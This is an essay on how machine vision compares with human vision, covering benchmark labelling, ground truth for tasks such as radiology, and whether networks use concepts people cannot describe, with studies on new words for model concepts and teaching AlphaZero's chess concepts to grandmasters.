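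It is less clear whether networks should reproduce human illusions. Some people don't experience certain illusions at all, and how strongly someone experiences one doesn't predict well how strongly they will experience another. Lonnqvist and colleagues therefore think it premature to demand illusions from networks, since nobody knows which ones reflect something essential about human vision. Their position conflicts with the view that any correct account of human vision must produce the same errors people make. Whether a model needs to reproduce an illusion depends largely on what the model is meant to cover. A complete model of human vision has to include the shift in an object's apparent position after someone watches motion, but a model of how people name objects could leave it out.

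They propose studying networks as biologists study another species, as visual systems in their own right, with a focus on how they differ from human vision. If a network recognises objects without something that people have, then recognition doesn't require it, and researchers can ask what else it might be for. For instance, networks recognise objects well without an explicit step that first separates an object from its background, which some had thought necessary. That step may have other advantages, or it may be an accident of evolution.

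The comparison with biology has limits. Networks learn from photographs people took and often from labels people wrote, so a network's likeness to a person may come from the training data. A lesson drawn from a difference is also only as reliable as the test that found it. Lonnqvist and colleagues also gave the example that networks recognise objects without using shape, but later experiments contradicted this.

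### Where the labels come from

*The agency of computer vision models as optical instruments* (Smits and Wevers, 2022) traces how the makers of six major image collections chose their categories and finds a good deal of improvisation. ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, but its makers selected the 1,000 classes for their competition at random and then removed obscure ones by hand. The makers of Caltech 101 found their categories by flipping through a dictionary. For MS COCO, researchers asked children aged four to eight to name the things they saw around them, voted on the candidates, and dropped those for which they couldn't easily find more than 5,000 pictures.

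The availability of pictures shaped the other lists too. Caltech 256 has a category for Cartman, the *South Park* cartoon character, probably because pictures of him were easy to find in 2007. Searching the web by keyword favours things with obvious names and a definite look, so a category like "philanthropist" is nearly impossible to fill. Several collections rely on the photo site Flickr, which was busiest around 2010, and three of the six collections include the iPod.

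A score on such a test shows how well a model sorts photographs into the categories on one particular list. Whether the score is good evidence about vision depends on the category. Monkeys see much as we do but fail to extend categories that rest on human culture to new examples, so a network may fail on one of those categories for reasons other than poor vision. People also disagree about whether some labels should exist. In 2020 Google stopped labelling people in photographs as male or female, on the grounds that gender can't be determined from appearance. Some of ImageNet's makers, by contrast, proposed adding labels for gender, age and skin colour to make the collection more representative.

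Once a dataset has a list of categories, people have to label images with it. About 50,000 online workers helped to build ImageNet. MS COCO rated its workers and discarded the labels of those it considered bad. This removes careless answers but may also remove honest disagreement, and the finished label records neither.

### Relabelling the same photographs

Klein, Brendel and Wichmann found that some labels are wrong. Perhaps more often, a label is correct but incomplete, as when a photograph has one official label but also shows a second object that is just as prominent.

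| | Official label | Second object | Neither | Score if either object counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88 | 5 | 7 | 93% |
| Model B | 85 | 8 | 7 | 93% |

Model A leads by three points on the official labels, but the lead disappears when either object in a two-object image counts as correct. Model A may have learned which object the labellers tended to mention.

In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Lucas Beyer and colleagues relabelled ImageNet's test photographs using a more careful procedure that allowed several labels per photograph. Recent models' gains over earlier ones were substantially smaller on the new labels than on the old, so part of the apparent progress had come from models getting better at reproducing the quirks of the original labelling.

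### One picture with several right answers

Better labelling can't always produce a single answer. Firestone points out that one person looking at Michelangelo's *David* might say "man" and another "marble", though they see the same thing. Suppose ten people name a photograph of it, and two models give these probabilities:

| | Statue | Man | Marble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
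| First model | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Second model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

If the official label is "statue", the usual loss is −log p(statue). The first model's loss is 0.02 and the second's is 0.51, so the first is much better. If the aim is to match the whole range of human answers, the loss is

−Σ h(k) log m(k),

where h(k) is the share of people who gave label k and m(k) is the model's probability for it. Now the first model scores 1.85 and the second 0.90, and the order is reversed. If any label that somebody gave counts as correct, the models tie, because both put "statue" first.

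All ten people gave correct answers. "Statue" names the object, "man" names what it depicts, and "marble" names its material. The 0.30 for "man" therefore doesn't mean a 30% chance that a man is there. A driverless car that treated it as that probability might brake for a statue.

If six people call a blurred animal a cat and four call it a fox, at least four of them are wrong, because the animal can't be both. Their disagreement is a sign of real doubt about what the image shows. Recording all ten answers is a good way to predict what the next person will say, but finding out what the animal was would take a sharper photograph or someone who was there.

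Researchers can avoid the problem by leaving out pictures that people name differently. For the free-naming test with CoCa, eight volunteers first named the candidate photographs, and the researchers kept only those on which all eight agreed. This makes accuracy easy to define, but the result doesn't apply to the kind of picture they left out. In tasks where people disagree, such as the THINGS odd-one-out judgements, even an ideal model falls well short of a perfect score.

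### Choosing a standard for the task

Whether human categories are the right standard depends on what would make an answer wrong. If it would be wrong because people wouldn't accept it, they are. Human categories also tend to make a system's mistakes easier to anticipate, because people can watch for a known confusion between cats and foxes but not for one between cats and an unnamed pattern of pixels. Training towards human similarity judgements also helped networks learn from single examples. But if an answer could be wrong even though everybody accepted it, the standard has to come from a measurement or from what happens afterwards.

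Human labels are the right standard for photo search. Someone who types "sofa" wants pictures of what they call a sofa, and only human usage determines which pictures qualify. Each picture should have many labels, since a photograph of a tabby on a sofa belongs in the results for "cat", "sofa" and perhaps "cosy". The person searching is the best judge of the results, and their words may differ from those of whoever labelled the benchmark. How accurately people name objects after seeing them for 200 milliseconds is irrelevant to this task.

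Whether a patient has cancer doesn't depend on what radiologists think. Suppose radiologists read scans from 1,000 patients and correctly identify 15 with cancer, with no false alarms. Biopsies and follow-up later show that 20 of the patients had it. One model flags the same 15 patients as the radiologists. Another flags all 20 and nobody else.

| | Judged by the radiologists' labels | Judged by the later diagnosis |
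|---|---|---|
| Model that copies radiologists | Finds 15 of 15, no false alarms | Finds 15 of 20, no false alarms |
| Model that finds every cancer | Finds 15 of 15, five false alarms | Finds 20 of 20, no false alarms |

Judged by the radiologists' labels, the better model looks worse, because the five patients it could have helped count as its errors. The later diagnosis is a better standard, but imperfect. Doctors usually take biopsies only when something already looks suspicious, follow-up can take years, and a pathologist still has to interpret the tissue. Some tumours would never have caused harm, so a hospital should also check whether using the model improves patients' outcomes. A model can also match the diagnosis by relying on a shortcut. Radiologists' performance is still a useful comparison, because they would otherwise read the scan.

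A robot reaching for a mug succeeds if it lifts the mug without dropping or breaking it. Sensors can record most of that, and the robot can try thousands of times without anyone labelling a picture. It doesn't matter whether people would call the object a mug or a cup. Categories useful for grasping may group a mug with a saucepan, because both have handles, and separate a mug full of hot tea from an empty one. Human categories matter again when someone asks for "the blue mug", because the robot can then grasp an object perfectly and still bring the wrong one.

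## Whether machine vision can be understood without human concepts

A robot that groups mugs with saucepans because both have handles is using a category with no common name, but anyone can understand it once somebody points out the handles. It would be much stranger if a network relied on a category that nobody could explain after years of study. Pierucci and colleagues think that such categories may exist and that researchers could study them anyway. Their argument, published in September 2026, comes down to three premises:

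1. Trained models use some distinctions that match no human concept.
2. Methods that start from human labels mainly find the distinctions that models share with people.
3. Researchers can locate, measure and manipulate a distinction before anyone can say what it means.

If these premises are true, researchers can study and partly understand models in terms drawn from the models themselves. Pierucci and colleagues write about language models but intend their argument to apply to other models, including vision models.

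The term xeno-representation, from the Greek word for "foreign", refers to a distinction that a model represents and uses but that people can't adequately relate to concepts of their own. Few things would qualify. An unfamiliar combination such as a mermaid doesn't, because anyone who knows what a woman and a fish are can understand it. A new idea doesn't qualify either if people understand it when they hear it.

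### Where researchers have looked

Suppose a network has 1,000 features, and 400 of them match something on a list of human concepts. Network Dissection, which compares units with concepts outlined in images, could find only those 400. Someone who saw only its results might conclude that the network uses human categories. Pierucci and colleagues add that even when a method needs no labels, researchers tend to judge it by whether people can name the features it finds. Offert and Bell earlier made a similar complaint about feature visualisations, which researchers adjust until people can read them.

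This bias is real, but it doesn't affect all research on vision. Researchers find metamers and adversarial perturbations through searches that don't require a list of human concepts for a network's features, and both have revealed much that people can't recognise. The bias explains why researchers might have missed xeno-representations, but it doesn't show that they exist.

Some of the overlap between human and machine concepts is probably not an artifact of the methods used to find it. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* examined a Google DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. The researchers could still read many human chess concepts from its internal activity. Because they started from human concepts, this method could not reveal any others. But a second method, which used no labels, also found several factors that people could interpret. There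 is more reason to expect human concepts in vision models than in AlphaZero, because vision models learn from photographs that people chose to take.

### What the counting argument proves

Pierucci and colleagues argue mathematically that a network has more possible distinctions than people have descriptions. At any layer, the network's state is a list of numbers. A property is any set of states, such as all the states in which a whisker detector is active. A description is a finite string of symbols, so someone could in principle put them all in a numbered list. By Cantor's theorem, an infinite collection of states has too many subsets to fit in such a list, so some properties have no finite description.

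Real networks have a finite number of states, because computers store numbers with limited precision. A network with N states has 2ᴺ properties. Ten units that can each be on or off have 1,024 states, and so about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ properties. An alphabet of 30 characters allows only about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ descriptions that are 100 characters long, so nearly every property of even this tiny network needs a longer description.

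But the same calculation applies to ten light switches. Nearly all of these properties are arbitrary collections of states that make no difference to what the system does. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and count something as a representation only if it reliably tracks some regularity and takes part in the model's computation. They say it is an empirical question whether any such representation lies beyond human concepts.

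The argument is also weak for trained networks because a network's weights are already a finite description of everything it computes. A vision transformer with 86 million weights, stored at two bytes each, fits into 172 megabytes, and every distinction it makes depends on the contents of that file. We want to know whether people can describe these distinctions briefly, in terms they can use, and we can't learn that by counting.

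In one experiment, networks of five designs learned real categories from perturbations that looked like noise to people. This is the best evidence from vision that networks use patterns people can't see. People may still be able to understand such patterns. Physicists understand infrared light well, though they can't see it. Ophthalmologists could not tell men's retinas from women's until Delavari and colleagues measured the differences and taught them what to look for.

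### What else an unfamiliar feature could be

An unfamiliar feature may simply lack a name, like the gap between a cat's ears. Researchers can test this by showing people examples of the feature and seeing whether they can recognise new ones.

A feature may also respond to several familiar things, such as fur, shadows under furniture and the colour orange. Each is easy to describe, but a person looking for one property they all share will fail to find it. Researchers can check for this by editing the pictures so that only one of the suspected things is present.

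The feature may be a product of the method used to find it. Colin and colleagues' second sparse autoencoder reproduced only some of the features from their first, and a feature that appears in only one autoencoder may reflect how that autoencoder divided up the activity. Even a reproducible pattern can come from the processing, as with Buckner's artefacts.

Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for structures that researchers can find repeatedly and that change the model's behaviour when altered, but whose descriptions remain poor or keep changing. These conditions rule out many artifacts of the method, but they can't distinguish features that nobody has described well yet from features that nobody ever could. Finding a good description would rule out a candidate, but no experiment can show that one will never be found.

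Pierucci and colleagues give hypothetical examples. One is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a scene in which the most eye-catching object turns out to be part of the background. "Violated expectation" describes these fairly well, though they suggest that the model's distinction might be more precise. Such a feature would refine a human concept without showing that the model had one we could never grasp.

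The first premise is therefore plausible but unproven. Networks certainly use distinctions that people have not described, but there is no clear case of one that people could not describe.

### Prediction, control and understanding

The third premise has much better support. To test whether a feature matters, a researcher sets its strength, Z, and observes an outcome, Y, such as whether the model answers "cat". The feature has an effect if

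P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z)),

where "do" means that the researcher sets the value instead of waiting for it to occur. Nothing in this test requires a name for the feature. Pierucci and colleagues recommend comparing the result with the effect of an equally large change in a random direction, since any disturbance might alter the answer. They also recommend testing on new data, because a researcher who tries enough features will find some striking effects by chance. Switching a feature off needs care too. Setting it to zero may put the network in a state that no photograph produces, so an average value may be a better baseline.

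Researchers can also find out how distinctions relate to one another without naming them. Pierucci and colleagues cite a learned map of smells that places molecules closer together the more similar they smell. The map also predicts receptor, neural and behavioural responses in distantly related species, although most of its dimensions have no everyday names.

It is less clear that such knowledge amounts to understanding. Babylonian astronomers could predict lunar eclipses from an 18-year cycle without knowing that the Earth's shadow caused them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that anyone with a network's weights has an exact program for its behaviour, but nobody considers that enough to understand it. They add that mapping the whole nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* wasn't enough to give biologists a meaningful understanding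 of the worm either.

The researchers in the earlier example can switch a network's "cat" feature on and off but can't say what it picks out. They understand how the feature affects the network's answer, but not what activates it. To find out whether a photograph of a lynx in fog will activate it, they have to run the network. They would understand the feature much better if they could predict this for new kinds of picture as well as familiar ones.

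For some purposes, it is enough to control a model's behaviour, and an engineer can remove a feature from a diagnostic model without knowing what it represents. Deciding whether to remove it is harder, because the feature might respond to the disease or to the portable imaging machine used for the sickest patients. A vision scientist who wants to explain how the network recognises cats also needs to know what the feature responds to.

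People can understand something without having a familiar concept for it. Nothing that people see or handle behaves like the spin of an electron, but physicists understand spin because they know how it relates to other quantities and can calculate the results of new experiments. Spin became a human concept as they learned this. Someone who came to understand a network's feature this well would also have gained a new concept. It therefore makes sense to talk of understanding machine vision through new concepts rather than existing ones, but much less sense to talk of understanding it without any human concepts.

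### Untranslatable languages and the experience of bats

Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) raises a similar problem for the idea that some people might think in concepts completely different from ours. Davidson associates a conceptual scheme with a set of languages that can be translated into one another (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)*, 1998). A different scheme would then be a language we can't translate into ours.

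Davidson argues that if we couldn't translate any of a supposed language, we would have little reason to think it was a language at all. If we could translate part of it, we would have to assume that its speakers were right about most things, since otherwise we could not work out what their words meant. Any remaining oddities could be differences of opinion or of usage. For example, a friend who calls a ketch a yawl may have misjudged the boat or may use the word "yawl" differently. Davidson concludes that we never have good grounds for saying that someone has a different conceptual scheme. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) replies that there could be alternative schemes even if every language is translatable, and that Davidson's argument relies on an equivocation.

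Davidson's demand for evidence applies to networks too. Anyone who says that a feature has a meaning beyond human understanding has to explain why it has a meaning at all. But Davidson's interpreter has only the speakers' words, behaviour and surroundings, whereas a researcher can change a state inside a network and see whether the answer changes. If it does, that is good evidence that the network uses a distinction, even if nobody can translate it. Davidson's argument is therefore a problem for the claim that networks have untranslatable meanings, but not for the claim that they use distinctions nobody has described.

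Partial translation into human concepts may be useful to researchers. People already understand much of what vision models respond to, including edges, curves and cats' faces. They can describe an unfamiliar feature by how it differs from these, for example as "active for most cats, but not for cats seen from behind".

Pierucci and colleagues also mention Thomas Nagel's essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). Bats find their way by listening to the echoes of their own calls. Nagel argued that we could know everything about a bat's body and behaviour and still not know what perceiving by echoes is like for the bat. A person who imagines having webbed arms and hanging upside down learns only what it would be like for a *person* to live that way. He also thought there may be facts we have reason to believe in but could never state or comprehend.

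Nagel assumes that bats have experiences. Nobody has established that image classifiers do, and inspecting their workings doesn't settle the question. If a network did have experiences, a complete list of its features might leave them out. But Pierucci and colleagues make a claim about representation, and for that the bat is an encouraging example. An echo that returns after 10 milliseconds comes from something about 1.7 metres away. Biologists can test which delays a bat can tell apart, and explain how it uses them, without knowing what hearing the echo is like.

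Nagel's warning about imagination applies to machine vision. Someone who looks at a feature visualisation and tries to imagine seeing the world that way learns how the picture looks to a person. To find out what the feature does in the network, they have to measure its effects there.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues take a middle position. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, and argue that people need new words for the machines' concepts. They concede that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, but note that the description could be very long. People would find it hard to discuss buildings if they had to define a house every time they mentioned one. A short word also combines easily with others, as in "houseboat".

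New words could also stop people from assuming that a model's concepts match human ones. Researchers found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human idea of sentiment. They doubt that better models will come to share all our concepts. The evidence on convergence gives no strong reason to expect this, since it mostly shows that models agree about which items are close neighbours.

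Their experiments concern language models. They added a new word to a model's vocabulary and left all its existing weights unchanged. Training adjusted only the vector for the new word, E, to minimise the average of

L(x, y₊, y₋),

where x is a request containing the new word, y₊ is an answer that shows the intended meaning and y₋ is one that doesn't. The loss L falls as the model comes to prefer y₊.

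Hewitt and colleagues taught the model Gemma a new word for varied answers, then asked it to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the right number within ten tries 69% of the time. Without the new word, Gemma mostly guessed 5 or 7 and had about a 20% chance of success after 100 tries. With the word, its guesses were far more varied. Variety is a human concept that the researchers wanted the model to follow, but they also tried the reverse, with a word for whatever Gemma itself rated as a good answer. When they used this word to ask for "extremely good" answers, Gemma's average rating was 3.8 out of 5, and 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. The word captured something about the model's preferences, but the difference was modest.

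Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, went further by asking a model what its new words meant. They trained seven words, for such things as short, flattering or wrong answers, and measured how far each one moved the model from its usual behaviour towards the training examples:

share of gap closed = (result − usual behaviour) / (training examples − usual behaviour).

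They then replaced each word with the model's own explanation of it and measured the effect again.

| What the request contained | Average share of gap closed |
|---|---|
| The new word | 92% |
| A summary of the model's descriptions of the word | 83% |
| The most effective one-word synonym the model gave | 39% |

Some of the synonyms made little sense to people. For a word that produced single-sentence answers, the model suggested "lack" as one synonym. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to a single sentence. The word also shortened the answers of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such a word a machine-only synonym.

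The ordinary English word "lack" has a predictable effect on two models, so it can be used to control them, but it would not help a person guess what the new word means. The test measures whether an explanation works on a model, so people may not find a high-scoring explanation informative. Hewitt adds in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that nobody yet knows under what conditions models can describe what they have learned in this way.

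The researchers also chose most of these concepts themselves, so the experiments provide little evidence about concepts that only machines have. The closest case was a word for answers that Gemini would rate as more probable than a reference answer. The model produced such answers 67% of the time when given the word, and 28% of the time when given five examples instead. A word can therefore convey a property that is hard to show by example, but people still have to work out what makes Gemini rate an answer as probable.

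A later study was less favourable to new words. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) taught the model Mistral 7B one word for short answers and another for answers suitable for children. For short answers, plain instructions closed 94.8% of the gap and the new word closed 95.5%. For children's answers, instructions closed 85.7% and the new word only 69.2%. When a request contained both words, the effect of the children's word dropped to 23.4%. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues had more success with combinations, perhaps because they trained several words together on examples that showed more than one property. New words seem to offer little advantage when ordinary words will do, so their value depends on whether machines have concepts that are hard to express in ordinary words.

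In *VLMs Need Words* (2026), researchers taught vision-language models arbitrary names for shapes, such as "Mary", "cup" or a random string of characters. Afterwards, a classifier could identify the shapes more accurately from the models' internal activity. The training also gave the models practice with the shapes, so the names may not explain all of the improvement. Still, if words change how a model represents shapes, some of the human concepts that researchers find in vision-language models may exist because people taught the models to name things.

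### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People can sometimes learn a machine's concept without having a word for it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts behind the program's plans. For a given chess position, AlphaZero considers many continuations. The researchers compared its internal activity z⁺ along the line of play it preferred with its activity z⁻ along a worse line, and looked for the sparsest vector v that satisfied

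v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. The vector represents something that increases under the better plan. No human label enters the calculation.

Most of the vectors the researchers found were useless or already familiar, so they filtered them in two steps. They first kept only the concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from example positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only those that fitted AlphaZero's representations of its own games better than its representations of human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. Out of 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would survive both steps.

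Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on 13 of the remaining concepts. They solved one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved a new set based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
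| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen and still come out ahead. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the training and two of four afterwards.

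Schut and colleagues describe the concept in terms of better-placed pieces and the opponent's weaknesses, but warn that their description may not capture everything. The grandmasters learned the concept from examples, without a label or description, so people can begin to use a machine's concept before anyone has explained it well.

The study is small, though, and the grandmasters may have learned something more general from AlphaZero's solutions, such as to look harder for strange-looking moves in any position. Schut and colleagues consider this possible but think that players of this strength already look for such moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions would have helped settle the question. The researchers made this comparison only with a weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned a concept faster from positions that illustrated it than from random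 ones.

The study also can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people can't learn, because the researchers kept only concepts that another player, even a program, could learn from examples. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes a grandmaster who found the right move in a puzzle before training but not in a new puzzle afterwards. The concept involved giving up material to gain space, and the researchers suggest that it may need more examples or be inherently difficult.

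The grandmasters could also see every piece on the board and follow AlphaZero's plan move by move, an advantage that people looking at photographs may not have. Nobody can follow a faint pattern of pixels in this way, and people might not be able to learn a visual feature from examples if they can't see what the examples have in common.

### A visual feature that people describe differently

*Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020) tested whether people can learn a vision model's own groupings. The study used SeLa and MoCo, two methods for training networks on images without labels, to sort photographs into groups. People saw examples from one group and then chose which of two new photographs belonged to it, without having to say what the group was. Guessing would be right half the time.

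The table compares groups by purity, the share of photographs with the group's most common ImageNet label. Low-purity groups match human labels poorly.

| Method | Purity of the groups | Correct when the other photograph was random | Correct when it came from the most similar group |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeLa | 30–40% | 71.8% | 55.3% |
| SeLa | 90–100% | 98.8% | 72.2% |
| MoCo | 30–40% | 89.8% | 56.8% |
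| MoCo | 90–100% | 99.2% | 74.8% |

People learned the gist of most groups, including many that didn't match a label, but had trouble telling similar groups apart. For the least pure groups, they did only slightly better than guessing. The networks might have been using a distinction that people couldn't pick up from the examples. But a method that sorts photographs into groups has to draw boundaries somewhere, and some of them may be arbitrary. Researchers have to intervene on a network to find out whether it uses a particular boundary.

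For a single feature, this is easy. Suppose a sparse autoencoder finds a feature in the last layer of DINOv2, and a simple classifier uses that layer to recognise cats. If the feature has strength a and direction v in the photograph of the tabby, and w holds the classifier's weights for "cat", switching the feature off changes the "cat" score by

−a(w · v).

With a = 4 and w · v = 0.3, the score falls by 1.2. If the other scores stay the same, the odds of the answer "cat" fall by a factor of e¹·², or about 3.3.

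Suppose the feature is active along the cat's belly, the rim of a basin and the fold of a curtain. One person might describe it as "soft edges", another as "shadows" and a third as "something hanging down". Such disagreement is realistic, because among the models that Colin and colleagues tested, people's descriptions agreed least for DINOv2.

Researchers would know a good deal about such a feature. They could measure how active it is in each part of any photograph and calculate exactly how it affects the "cat" score. They could also check whether it also appears in a second autoencoder and whether other networks have something similar.

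They would not know what property of the picture it responds to, or whether there is only one. The three descriptions might be poor descriptions of the same property, or each might correctly describe a different part of a composite. Nine example photographs, the number Colin and colleagues used, might also be too few to rule out wrong guesses.

Researchers could use the method of Laina and colleagues to test whether people can learn a feature they can't describe. They could show people many more examples, without asking for a description, and test whether they can predict the feature's activity in new photographs. If people can, they have learned the feature and lack only a word for it. If they can't, but an independently trained network can learn it from the same examples, the feature is more likely to be a real regularity that people miss. Even then, somebody might later find a measurement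 that explains it, as Delavari and colleagues did for some of the differences between men's and women's retinas.
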